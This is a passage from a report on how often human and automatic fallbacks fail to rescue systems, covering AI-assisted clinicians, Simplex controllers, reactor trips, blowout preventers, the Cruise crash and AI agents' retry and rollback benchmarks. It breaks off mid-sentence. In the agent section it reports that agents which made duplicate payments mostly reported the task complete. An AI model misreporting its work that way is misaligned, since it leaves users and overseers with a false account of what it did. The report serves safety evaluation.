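When an AI tool gives a clinician wrong advice that could harm a patient, the clinician can rescue the case by rejecting the advice in time. The failure-to-rescue rate should include only cases where the AI was wrong.

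In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods describe a study they published in npj Digital Medicine. They asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases each and rate from 1 to 10 how worried they were about each patient. Depending on the experimental condition, participants had no AI help, a predicted chance of an emergency, AI notes on the patient's vital signs, or both.

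The researchers measured how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with having no AI, participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A fall of 100% means they rated emergencies as no more worrying than other cases, and a larger fall means they rated emergencies as less worrying.

Participants without AI easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong, so the tool had stopped those who used it from making judgments they could otherwise have made. Adding notes on the vital signs to a prediction made no significant difference. Notes shown alone helped and misled participants in the same way as predictions did, but less. Most participants were students working from records, and rating a patient as worrying is not the same as calling a doctor, so we cannot tell from the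 study how many patients would have come to harm.

Experienced radiologists overrule an AI system's errors more often than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups chose the wrong category about 20% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose the wrong category about 80% of the time and the most experienced about 55%. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to classify anyway, and a wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer.

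### What average accuracy hides

Suppose clinicians working alone are right in 85% of cases. They then get an AI tool that is right in 95%. With its help, they are right in 98% of the cases where the tool is right and 20% of those where it is wrong:

$$0.95 \times 98\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 94.1\%$$

Average accuracy has risen by nine points and most patients are better off, but the clinicians miss 80% of the tool's errors. If a new version is right in 99% of cases and nothing else changes, average accuracy rises to 97.2% while the failure-to-rescue rate stays at 80%. As the tool improves, its errors affect the average less, so a hospital that tracks only the average could wrongly believe that its clinicians reliably catch the tool's errors.

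In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that critics judge AI too harshly by testing it alone. If a laboratory worker notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%, both miss only 6%, so an imperfect assistant is still worth having. The 6% figure is correct if their errors are independent, because the worker then misses 20% of the 30% of hazards that the assistant misses. But if the worker trusts the assistant and misses 60% of those hazards, both miss 18% of all hazards, barely less than the 20% the worker would miss alone.

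Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors are the most dangerous kind but expects them to be uncommon when the AI only double-checks a person's work. The nursing study casts doubt on this when people see the AI's answer before forming their own. A hospital could ask clinicians to record their judgment before seeing the AI's, though this takes time and they may still change a correct answer.

### Lost skills and missing staff

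The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. The machine does the routine work, so the operators get little practice, but they need more skill than before because they take over only when something unusual has happened. They also have to watch a process that almost never goes wrong, which people do badly.

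In the French simulator study, drivers who covered more kilometres a year were more likely to avoid a crash. This is slight evidence that practice helps. If so, people whose cars do most of the driving will gradually get worse at rescuing them. But people who drive a lot may also differ in other ways. Schnebelen and colleagues' model, which combined mileage with tests of memory, coordination and self-control, predicted the outcome correctly for 71% of drivers, compared with 56% for guessing that everyone would succeed.

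Organisations can also lose the ability to take over. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper about banks and other regulated firms, Shelby (2026) argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". A human fallback counts as a control only if the firm has enough staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability.

One of Shelby's examples is a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' questions, with a call centre as the fallback. The fallback works as long as the call centre can handle the full load. But the better the assistant works, the more tempting it is to cut call centre staff. If the assistant handles 90% of questions and the firm, without changing its written fallback plan, keeps only enough staff for the other 10%, a failure of the assistant multiplies their work by ten.

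Shelby also describes failures that produce no alert. A model that scores loan applications may become steadily less accurate as a bank's customers change, while still answering every request on time. Monitoring that checks only whether the system is running will show no problem, so nobody will know to take over. Firms should therefore check the model's answers against known cases and decide in advance how inaccurate it can become before people take over.

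The argument is convincing but rests on invented examples, so we cannot infer from it how many firms have fallbacks of this kind. Firms could measure this fairly cheaply by switching off the AI for an afternoon, with preparations to protect customers, and recording how much of the work their staff complete.

### Rescues that leave no trace

The evidence so far may overstate how often human takeovers fail. A driver who steers a drifting car away from the kerb, a nurse who ignores a mistaken alert and an engineer who corrects an agent's command before it runs have all made successful rescues, but they are unlikely to report them. Experiments tend to use situations hard enough to make some people fail. People also handle problems that no designer foresaw, which test cases therefore omit.

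All this suggests that the failure-to-rescue rate in daily use is well below 28% or 44%, but it does not show how far below. Most unrecorded rescues are probably easy ones, and missed problems that end harmlessly by luck go unrecorded too. Google's simulations suggest one way to measure the rate better, which is to record every intervention and then estimate what would have happened without it.

### How to test a takeover

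A useful takeover test follows the general protocol for testing fallbacks, but people are harder to test because they perform differently when they expect a problem, and they learn from each attempt. In the 2019 meta-analysis, drivers responded faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. The evaluator should not announce when the problem will come, should give people time to get used to working with the automation, and should analyse each person's first attempt separately.

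The share of wrong advice in a test affects how clinicians respond to the AI. If it is wrong in half the cases, they will soon learn to distrust it. At a realistic error rate of 2%, a clinician who reads 200 cases will see only four errors, so the evaluator needs about 50 clinicians to collect 200 chances of a rescue. Because each clinician contributes several of those chances, the results will be somewhat less precise than 200 independent trials.

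The workload should match both a normal day and a bad one. For the engineer on call for the file-tidying agent, that means testing with other incidents under way, at hours when a real alert might arrive, and sometimes with no alert at all. The evaluator records the time of each step but scores the trial on whether any files were lost. The trial also counts as a failed rescue if the engineer never responds, or if the engineer saves the files by shutting down a server that another team needed and the evaluator has defined that as a harm.

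The results might look like this:

| Condition | Troubles | Cases ending in harm | Failure-to-rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, engineer free | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Alert, engineer busy with two other incidents | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| No alert | 100 | 70 | 70% |

If the engineer gets an alert while free in 60% of real incidents, gets one while busy in 30% and gets none in 10%, the expected failure-to-rescue rate is 22%. Nearly a third of the failures would come from incidents with no alert, which a test that always sounds the alarm would leave out.

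## Fallback controllers in vehicles, aircraft and industrial plant

A fallback controller takes over without waiting for a person, so it avoids the delays that make many human takeovers fail. Engineers have used these controllers in reactors, oil wells and aircraft for decades, and some of these industries have records of how they performed in real emergencies.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

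The Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance, pairs a complex, high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, lower-performance one that engineers can test thoroughly. A decision module switches between them. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), the design was then 20 years old and becoming more important as complex controllers began to use machine learning.

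In each control cycle, the system goes through four steps:

1. Sensors measure the state of the machine.
2. Both controllers calculate a command.
3. The decision module predicts where the complex controller's command would take the machine.
4. If the machine would stay in the safe region, the module passes the command on. Otherwise it hands control to the simple controller.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the safe region as the set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the machine within its safety limits from then on. A machine outside this region may still be rescuable. For example, a car too close to a wall to stop may still be able to swerve around it, but the car is outside the safe region if its simple controller can only brake.

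The module has to switch before the machine leaves the region, with a margin for how far the machine can move before the next check. Take a car approaching a wall at speed $v$, with a module that checks every $T$ seconds. The complex controller can accelerate at up to $c$, and the simple controller brakes at $a$. The module should switch if the distance to the wall, $d$, satisfies

$$d < vT + \tfrac{1}{2}cT^2 + \frac{(v+cT)^2}{2a}$$

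The first two terms are the distance the car could cover before the next check, and the last is its braking distance from the speed it could reach by then. At 20 metres per second, with a check every half second, acceleration of 2 and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the limit is about 54.4 metres. The car could stop in 40 metres if it braked at once, so the margin is about 14 metres.

The module also needs a rule for switching back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it waits until the machine has settled under the simple controller. Without this wait, the car might brake, speed up and brake again.

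*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes another version, in which engineers do not have to verify the simple controller in advance. The system keeps calculating safe paths as it runs and can always revert to the latest one.

### How the protection fails

Suppose the car is 55 metres from the wall at one check, just beyond the limit, and the complex controller accelerates. Half a second later the car is 44.8 metres away and travelling at 21 metres per second. The module switches to the fallback controller, and the car stops about 60 centimetres from the wall. The table compares this with three cases in which something goes wrong.

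| | Distance left when braking starts | Distance needed to stop | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 44.8 m | 44.1 m | No impact |
| The check comes half a second late | 34.0 m | 48.4 m | 12 m/s |
| The road is wet and the car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 44.8 m | 73.5 m | 13 m/s |
| The sensor overstates the distance by 15 m | 29.8 m | 44.1 m | 12 m/s |

An overloaded computer could make the check late. By the time the module switches to the fallback controller, the car has left the safe region and braking can only make the crash less severe.

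On the wet road, every component works as designed, but the designers defined the safe region for a dry one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as a basic constraint on Simplex, because a switching rule is only as good as the description of the region. If the designers assumed a wet road at all times, the module would switch at about 84 metres instead of 54, and many of those interventions on dry days would be wrongful activations.

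A faulty sensor can cause both the main controller and its backup to fail if they rely on the same data. In the drone system described in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), for example, both controllers receive the same sensor data. A backup that receives the same wrong distance reading as the main controller cannot correct it.

The computer itself can be another shared cause of failure. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system fault crashes the decision module or the simple controller, the safety guarantee no longer holds.

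### Reactor shutdowns

A nuclear reactor's protection system follows the same pattern, though its trusted fallback is to shut the reactor down rather than keep controlling it. The system monitors quantities such as pressure and temperature, and when enough readings cross their limits it triggers the shutdown, which engineers call a trip. A Westinghouse reactor does this by cutting power to the mechanisms that hold up its control rods, so the rods drop into the core and stop the nuclear reaction.

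Four studies for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counted unplanned reactor trips and how often the whole protection system failed. Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998) covered Westinghouse reactors in *Reliability Study*, and a companion NRC study covered General Electric reactors. Wierman, Beck and colleagues (2001) covered Combustion Engineering reactors in *Reliability Study*, and another volume covered Babcock & Wilcox reactors.

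| Reactor maker | Period | Unplanned trips | System failures | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 1984–1995 | 1,845 | 0 | 0.16% | Eide and colleagues |
| General Electric | 1984–1995 | 1,277 | 0 | 0.23% | NRC |
| Combustion Engineering | 1984–1998 | 612 | 0 | 0.49% | NRC |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 1984–1998 | 231 | 0 | 1.3% | NRC |

The four designs together had no failures in 3,965 trips, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 0.08% if the designs are similar enough to combine.

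The starting date helps to explain the zeros. In 1980, 76 of 185 control rods failed to insert fully at Browns Ferry in Alabama. In 1983, the breakers that should have cut the power at the Salem plant in New Jersey did not open automatically. The regulator then required changes to the breakers, and Eide and colleagues began their count in 1984 to see how the systems performed afterwards. Starting after the changes is reasonable for estimating current reliability, but it leaves out the best-known failures.

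These figures are also not failure-to-rescue rates. Some unplanned trips happen when the reactor is in no danger, for example because an instrument is faulty. A successful trip also does not always prevent harm, because the fuel keeps producing heat afterwards. At Fukushima in 2011, three running reactors shut down when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then disabled their cooling and all three melted down.

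Real demands on the fallback also become rarer as plants improve. An NRC summary reports that unplanned trips fell significantly at Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox plants. Fewer trips are good for safety but leave less evidence about how often the fallback fails. Babcock & Wilcox plants had only 231 trips, so the plausible failure rate ranged from below 0.001% to 0.83%.

### Scheduled tests and real trips

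Eide and colleagues built a fault tree to estimate failure rates too low to measure from trips alone. A fault tree is a diagram used to calculate the chance of a system failure from the failure rates of its components. Much of the data came from scheduled tests. For the older of two common Westinghouse designs, the estimate was one failure in about 45,000 demands if operators did nothing. The estimate from trips alone was one in 3,700. No failures had occurred in those trips, but the statistical method assumes half a failure in such cases. The higher rate reflects a shortage of data, not worse performance in real trips. Confirming the lower rate from trips alone would take about 136,000 trips without a failure.

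Scheduled tests and real trips reveal different faults because each routine test covers only part of the chain from sensor to breaker, while a real trip needs the whole chain to work. The quarterly test of a measuring channel bypasses the sensor, and the test of the logic circuits stops just before the breaker coils.

A real reactor trip can hide a broken part. In Combustion Engineering reactors, two devices can open the same breaker. If one fails, the other opens it and the trip looks normal. The NRC study notes that staff generally cannot detect such a failure during a trip unless both devices fail. An evaluator who watched only successful rescues would therefore miss the loss of a backup, but testing only the parts could miss a broken connection between them.

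About 95% of the estimated failure probability came from shared causes, and nearly half came from two circuit cards failing together. Maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant in 1989, but the reactor was shut down and staff found the fault before restarting it. Eide and colleagues left this event out of their main estimate and examined its effect separately.

Adding a human fallback cut the estimate by about 75%, because the manual switch bypasses those cards. The assumed chance that operators would fail to press the switch was 1% if the warning signals reached the control room and 50% if most did not. The operators and the automatic system partly depend on the same signals, so they are not independent fallbacks.

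### Blowout preventers

Blowout preventers' record in emergencies looks far worse than the reactors'. A blowout preventer is a stack of large valves on top of an oil or gas well. As a last resort, a pair of blades called the shear ram cuts through the drill pipe to seal the well.

After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in April 2010, the US government commissioned a report from Midé Technology Corporation. *Deep Water Drilling Risk Reduction Assessment* (2010) checked an earlier study by Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian risk-assessment company. DNV had found 11 relevant blowouts between 1980 and 2007, and counted five (45%) in which the blowout preventer failed. A fault tree based on component data gave a reliability of 99% for a preventer with one shear ram.

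With so few cases, the 45% could plausibly be anything from 17% to 77%. What counts as a success matters just as much. Midé searched the same database and found ten incidents, also with five failures:

| Date | What happened | Did Midé count a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| February 1984 | The shear ram lacked the power to cut the pipe, and a backup control also failed | Yes |
| September 1984 | An explosion had cut the hydraulic lines | Yes |
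| January 1985 | The preventer eventually closed the well | No |
| May 1988 | The crew had reportedly removed the preventer | No |
| November 1989 | The crew diverted the flow | No |
| January 1996 | The rams closed, but the flow did not change | Yes |
| November 1997 | The preventer closed, but gas had already risen above it | Yes |
| February 1999 | Nobody used the preventer | No |
| February 2000 | A worker accidentally pressed the button that disconnects the rig from the preventer | Yes, marked as uncertain |
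| September 2002 | Nobody used the preventer | No |

Midé Technology Corporation states that the preventer secured the well in the five cases without a failure, but its descriptions support this only for January 1985. In the other four, there is no sign that anyone tried to close the preventer. Excluding them leaves five failures in six cases. The 1988 case, in which the preventer was missing, would also count as a failed rescue if the measure covers the whole fallback and not just the equipment.

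A different bias makes the record overstate how often blowout preventers fail. It includes only blowouts, so it omits cases where a crew closed the preventer early enough to avoid one. A better measure would be the share of kicks, which are unwanted flows of fluid into a well that can lead to a blowout, that the preventer failed to contain. *Deepwater Kicks and BOP Performance*, from the US offshore safety regulator BSEE, recorded 48 kicks and 117 preventer failures in one group of deepwater wells. Those two figures can't be used to calculate that share, because the failures include equipment faults found when no kick was under way.

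How the cases were selected probably explains much of the gap between 1% and 45%, but emergency conditions matter too. Most inputs to the fault tree are the share of time a component is out of action because of a fault that hasn't yet been found by testing, such as 0.04% for a preventer that fails to close. These figures are little help in predicting whether the rams can cut a particular pipe against a flowing well, or whether the hydraulic lines will survive an explosion. In September 1984 the explosion was part of the emergency and also disabled the fallback.

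There is also little evidence about the backups. DNV assumed that an acoustic control, which sends a sound signal through the water, would work 75% of the time. Midé lowered this to 25%, citing the difficulty of sending sound through deep water. The database held only one case in which an acoustic control was available, and it failed after the rig lost power.

### Pull-ups in the F-16

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. Here the pilot takes the place of the complex controller. The pilot may be unconscious from the force of a turn, or too focused on a target to notice the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

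The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither reports how often the system was needed or how often it failed. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of deaths from ground collisions, but this is a claimed capability rather than a rate measured in service.

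The saves are strong evidence that the system works at least sometimes. But even with 12 saves and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 22%. If there were also three crashes of equipped aircraft in which the system should have acted, the rate would be 20%. Calculating the failure rate properly would require reviewing every ground collision and near miss by an equipped F-16, including those in which the system was switched off or damaged.

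Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. A pull-up during a low attack that the pilot had under control would be a wrongful activation, and pilots might respond by switching the system off. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in one early save the system acted "at the very last possible second". Acting this late keeps needless interventions rare but leaves almost no room for an error in the aircraft's position or the terrain map.

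### When a driverless car pulls over

When a driverless car cannot safely continue, it performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, because it cannot simply switch off at speed. It stops where the risk to its passengers and other people is as low as possible. Depending on the fault and the traffic, it might stop in its lane, pull over to the kerb or drive on slowly to a safer place.

Each option depends on different parts of the car still working. Stopping in the lane requires little more than brakes, but another vehicle may hit the car from behind. It may therefore be the best choice on an empty side street but the worst on a motorway. Pulling over removes the danger of being hit from behind, but the car has to steer and detect what is around it, and the systems that do this may be the ones that have failed.

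Crash reports cannot show how often these manoeuvres end safely. In 2021 the US road-safety regulator began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but they have no crash to report when a car pulls over without a collision. The reports also miss other harms, such as when Waymo's stopped cars blocked traffic during the San Francisco power cut.

Companies could calculate a proper failure rate from their own logs. They would need to count every manoeuvre, including those the car should have begun but did not, and follow each case until somebody has moved the car or it has safely resumed its trip. Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether one manoeuvre in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand ends badly.

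### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. It began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres and reaching roughly 12 kilometres per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

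Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the collision for Cruise, found that the car had detected an impact but wrongly classified it as a side impact. The software responded to side impacts by moving the car out of traffic. The car's cameras had captured the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of her, so the car moved off with her underneath.

The rescue therefore went wrong at two of its four steps. The car detected that something had happened but misidentified it, and then began moving again after it had stopped. In Simplex terms, the sensor data were available, but the software estimated the state incorrectly from them. Pulling over would have been reasonable if that estimate had been correct.

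If the harm being counted is the taxi hitting the woman, the rescue had already failed before the pull-over, perhaps unavoidably. If it is further injury after the first impact, the fallback caused it. A count of wrongful activations would not include the pull-over, because the car was in trouble, so cases in which the fallback made things worse need a separate count. This case is easy to classify because the car would not have dragged the woman if it had stayed still.

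Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a similar collision. A rule to stay still after every impact would be simple to verify, but dangerous on a railway crossing or in front of fast traffic. The software could instead be required to confirm that nobody is under the car before moving, and to ask for remote help when it cannot. Some cars would then wait in the road for longer, but a needless wait is usually much less harmful than a wrong decision to move.

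### Faults that nobody has listed

A major advantage of the Simplex design for learned systems is that nobody has to predict how the complex controller will fail. If a neural network steers towards a wall, the decision module needs only the distance, the speed and the available braking, regardless of whether the network misread a sign or learned faulty behaviour in training.

The advantage is smaller when the decision module also depends on a learned system to perceive its surroundings. A reactor's protection system measures physical quantities, and in a Westinghouse reactor at least three separate measurements can generally trigger a trip for any upset that requires one. A car has no equivalent instrument for detecting a pedestrian underneath it. If the fallback relies on the same learned perception as the driving software, a single perception error can cause the initial failure and also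 make the fallback respond wrongly. A separate sensor, such as one that detects objects under the car, would protect against some of these errors.

No equation defines the safe region for an AI agent that works with files or payments, but engineers can build a partial fallback controller. For example, a simple program could allow deletions only while a recent backup exists, and freeze the account otherwise. This would protect the files from permanent loss, but it wouldn't stop the agent from emailing them to a stranger.

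Learned systems also make it harder to choose the right rescue. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have an outdated estimate of the cup's position, the grip may be unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late. Looking again could solve the first problem, but repeating the same unsuitable grip could break the cup. A log that records only "missed grasp" would not distinguish these causes, although the fallback may handle one well and another badly.

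An evaluator can't apply the failure rates for reactors or blowout preventers to AI fallbacks. The reactor figures describe equipment that changed slowly and faced upsets engineers had studied for years. A developer, by contrast, may replace a learned model several times a year, and each new version may cause different problems for the same fallback to handle.

The nuclear industry's way of collecting evidence is easier to copy. US plants had to report whenever the protection system was out of action, and most component faults went into a second database. For the Westinghouse study alone, engineers reviewed about 15,000 records and marked those in which they could not tell whether the safety function had failed. An AI developer could keep similar records of every activation, every failure to activate when needed and every broken part found in a test. The developer could then detect a failing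 backup while the fallback as a whole still worked.

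## Rollback, retry and self-repair in AI agents

When an AI agent's action fails, there is often no engineer watching and no backup controller, so the agent or the harness that runs it has to repair the damage. There are four main ways to do this. The agent or harness can retry the failed action. After a crash, it can resume from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the work so far. It can roll back files and settings to an earlier state. It can also compensate for an action already taken in an outside system by taking a new one that offsets it, such as refunding a payment.

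### A payment whose confirmation is lost

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) uses a subscription renewal to show how an ordinary retry can go wrong. An agent renews a customer's subscription for $1,200. The payment company takes the money, but the network loses the company's reply, and the agent sees only a timeout. The agent sends the request again, and the customer pays $2,400.

The other recovery methods can fail too. If the agent resumes from a checkpoint saved before the payment, it will find the renewal still on its list and pay again. A rollback restores the agent's files but not the payment company's ledger, and it may erase the agent's only record of having tried to pay. A refund reverses the second charge, but only after somebody notices it.

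Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that looking up the customer's payments before retrying cannot always work. Suppose the request times out at noon, and at 12:01 the agent finds no charge on the account. The request may have been lost, or it may be waiting in a queue and go through at 12:05, and the agent can't tell which. If it pays again at 12:02, the customer may pay twice, and if it doesn't, the renewal may never happen. Waiting solves the problem only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

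An idempotency key, a unique label attached to a payment, prevents duplicate payments when an agent resends a request. The payment company acts on each key only once and answers any repeat with the original result, so the agent can safely retry until it gets a reply. This requires a payment company that supports keys and an agent that uses the same key for every retry of a payment.

Li tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing and email, in 25,930 runs. The strongest models, when told to perform every action exactly once, still produced duplicates at very different rates depending on the fault:

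| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way when the agent checked | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

In the last case, the agent saw an ordinary success message and had no reason to check. When every service accepted keys, agents attached them in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

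### UndoBench

UndoBench, published in October 2026, separates an agent's ability to do a task from its ability to recover. Sah and colleagues ran each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. In the main study the fault was always a lost confirmation. Let $C_i$ be 1 if the normal run of pair $i$ succeeded and 0 if it didn't, and let $F_i$ be the same for the run with the fault. Then

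$$\text{conditional recovery success rate} = \frac{\sum_i C_i F_i}{\sum_i C_i} = \frac{1{,}124}{2{,}406} = 46.7\%$$

The study had 2,880 pairs of runs, each made up of a normal run and a run with a fault. The agents succeeded in 2,406 of the normal runs (83.5%), and in 1,124 of those pairs they also succeeded despite the fault. In the 474 pairs where the agent failed the normal run, the results are of little use for measuring recovery, because the agent could not do the task even without a fault. These include all 240 pairs for one of the twelve tasks, replacing a stored file.

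Plain retry, which repeats a failed call up to three times, produced a duplicate in 53.3% of the runs with a fault. Adding keys raised the recovery rate only from 42.8% to 53.5%, because just three of the twelve tasks used services that supported them. In a later experiment where every service supported keys, agents recovered in 97.2% of cases with no duplicates.

The main study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. A follow-up tested two much newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. With plain retry, the newer models recovered in 21.5% of cases, about half the rate of the small models.

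This seems to contradict Li's finding that the strongest models almost never duplicate an action when only the reply is lost. The retry software probably explains much of the difference. In UndoBench, it repeats the call automatically, which leaves the model little chance to check first. Li's agents mostly decided for themselves whether to retry, and were told to avoid duplicates. When Li added automatic retries, the share of runs that did everything exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. UndoBench's low recovery rates may reflect the retry software more than the models' judgement.

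### When the fault strikes

Sah and colleagues also varied the timing of the fault, using the two newer models and four tasks that can fail partway through.

| When the fault struck | Recovery with plain retry | Recovery when the software checked first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action began | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through | 0% | 26% |
| After the action, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

Faults partway through an operation were the hardest to repair. In one task, the interrupted program left a lock file that blocked every new attempt. Checking before retrying showed that something was wrong but did not remove the file. Such checks helped with only one of the four tasks, where the agent found that a new cloud service already existed and could carry on from there.

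Across all twelve tasks, plain retry recovered 78.4% of cases when the fault came before the action and 21.5% when it came after. At those rates, plain retry would recover about 73% of real timeouts if nine in ten came before the action, but about 50% if half did. UndoBench does not measure how often real timeouts come before the action, so its averages do not predict how often an agent will recover in a particular company.

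The timing of faults in a test can also make the method that checks before retrying look better than it is. In a test where the fault always came after the action, this method recovered every case on the eleven tasks that agents could do. On seven of those tasks, however, it had no way to check whether the action had gone through, and it did not retry. That was right only because the action had always gone through. If a payment request had been lost on the way, not retrying would have left the bill unpaid.

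### How close this is to failure to rescue

Conditional recovery success is the closest existing measure to failure to rescue, since both count only cases where something has gone wrong. Subtracting it from 100% gives a failure rate of 53.3%, but this is not yet a failure-to-rescue rate.

UndoBench counts a run as a success only if the agent finishes the task with nothing missing or duplicated. An agent that stops halfway and asks a person for help fails, even if nobody is harmed. The measure also leaves out tasks the agent could not have done anyway. This makes sense for comparing agents but not for counting harm, because a customer charged twice for a renewal loses money whether or not the agent could otherwise have completed it.

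UndoBench's own count of duplicates is closer to a failure-to-rescue rate. If the harm is defined as a duplicate action and every lost confirmation counts as trouble, the rate for plain retry is 512 out of 960, or 53.3%, which matches the previous figure by coincidence. But in these runs the action had already gone through once, so doing nothing would have avoided the duplicate. The retry itself caused the harm, much as the Cruise taxi caused harm by trying to pull over.

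### Faults that look like success

An agent that hits a timeout at least has a sign that something is wrong. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared faults that produce an error message with faults in which a tool returns a believable but wrong value. The 1,920 trials used six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on tasks such as booking travel and managing files.

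Agents treated the tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked properly, so some of the 58.8% were probably lucky guesses. Telling one pair of models to check every result made no difference. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family. They changed their next action more often, but recovered about equally often.

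Kraishan counted a recovery when the agent left the files or bookings in the same state as in a run without the fault. Because the models vary from run to run, two runs without any fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Agents recovered in 60.4% of trials with a wrong value, which is close to that baseline, so the nearly 40% of trials without a recovery can't all be attributed to the fault. Of the four faults, only removing a tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%.

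The measure can also miss harm. If an agent reads a wrong bank balance and reports it to the user, the trial counts as a recovery because no file changed, even though the user may then spend money that isn't in the account.

### How far back to go

An agent that rolls back has to choose a restart point early enough to undo the mistake but late enough to avoid repeating work that was fine. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Lost in Recovery*, using agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They took tasks that one agent, EvoCUA-32B, had failed, restored the computer exactly to an earlier step and let the agent try again up to five times. Every later restart point they tried worked better than starting over, though the advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew.

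Those restorations were perfect, but agents seldom restore an earlier state perfectly themselves. When Bang and colleagues put EvoCUA-32B into a faulty state and let it continue, it returned to the earlier state less than 1% of the time. Explicitly asking agents to return raised the success rate by an average of 17.9 percentage points across all the agents tested.

The effect on task completion was much smaller. With a recovery step added, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from completing 70.3% of tasks to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Results varied enough between runs that neither change is clear. A poor restoration can also cause errors. One agent had to select some text and then align it, but after the rollback the mouse pointer was already on the alignment button, and the agent clicked it without selecting the text.

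Choosing which step to roll back to is hard because neither people nor software can reliably identify the one that caused a failure. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) proposes calculating a range of consecutive steps that contains the decisive error with a chosen level of confidence, then returning to the first step in that range. If the range is steps 12 to 15, the agent resumes from step 12.

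In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a reviewing model lets the agent continue if it has only missed a preparatory step, but orders a rollback if the agent is stuck in a loop or an earlier decision blocks all progress. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working memory together with its files, but keeps information from the failed attempt so that the agent can learn from it. It still cannot undo the $1,200 payment because, as Li notes, it treats actions in outside services as irreversible.

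### Robots that try again

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,163 failed actions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as it controlled robot arms and hands directly. The robot recovered from 38.9% of the failures within ten actions and from 57.7% by the end of the attempt, leaving 42.3% unrecovered.

| Type of failure | Recovered by the end |
|---|---|
| Movement left incomplete | 68.2% |
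| Object not grasped, or dropped | 63.7% |
| Collision or unintended movement | 59.1% |
| Held object out of line with its target | 35.7% |
| Tool used without the intended effect | 29.6% |

A robot that misses a cup can try again, but one that misaligns a plug with its socket tends to miss by the same small distance each time.

The recovery rate is 57.7% across all failed actions but 76.2% when only the first failure in each attempt is counted, because an attempt that goes badly can contain dozens of failed actions. Neither rate measures how often the robot finished its task, since an action counts as recovered even if the attempt later fails. Attempts with no failed action succeeded 75.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% for those with one or two, though harder tasks probably explain part of that gap. GPT-6 Astra also did the scoring, and its judgment of whether an action had succeeded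 matched the initial human label for 79% of a test sample.

### Repairs that damage something else

A repair can fix one service and break another, and most recovery scores would not show it. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, counted both. They introduced five kinds of fault, such as a memory leak and a wrong setting, into a test version of a social network and asked a language model to choose repairs. Their system, GuardedAct, first tries each repair on a simulated copy and then calculates

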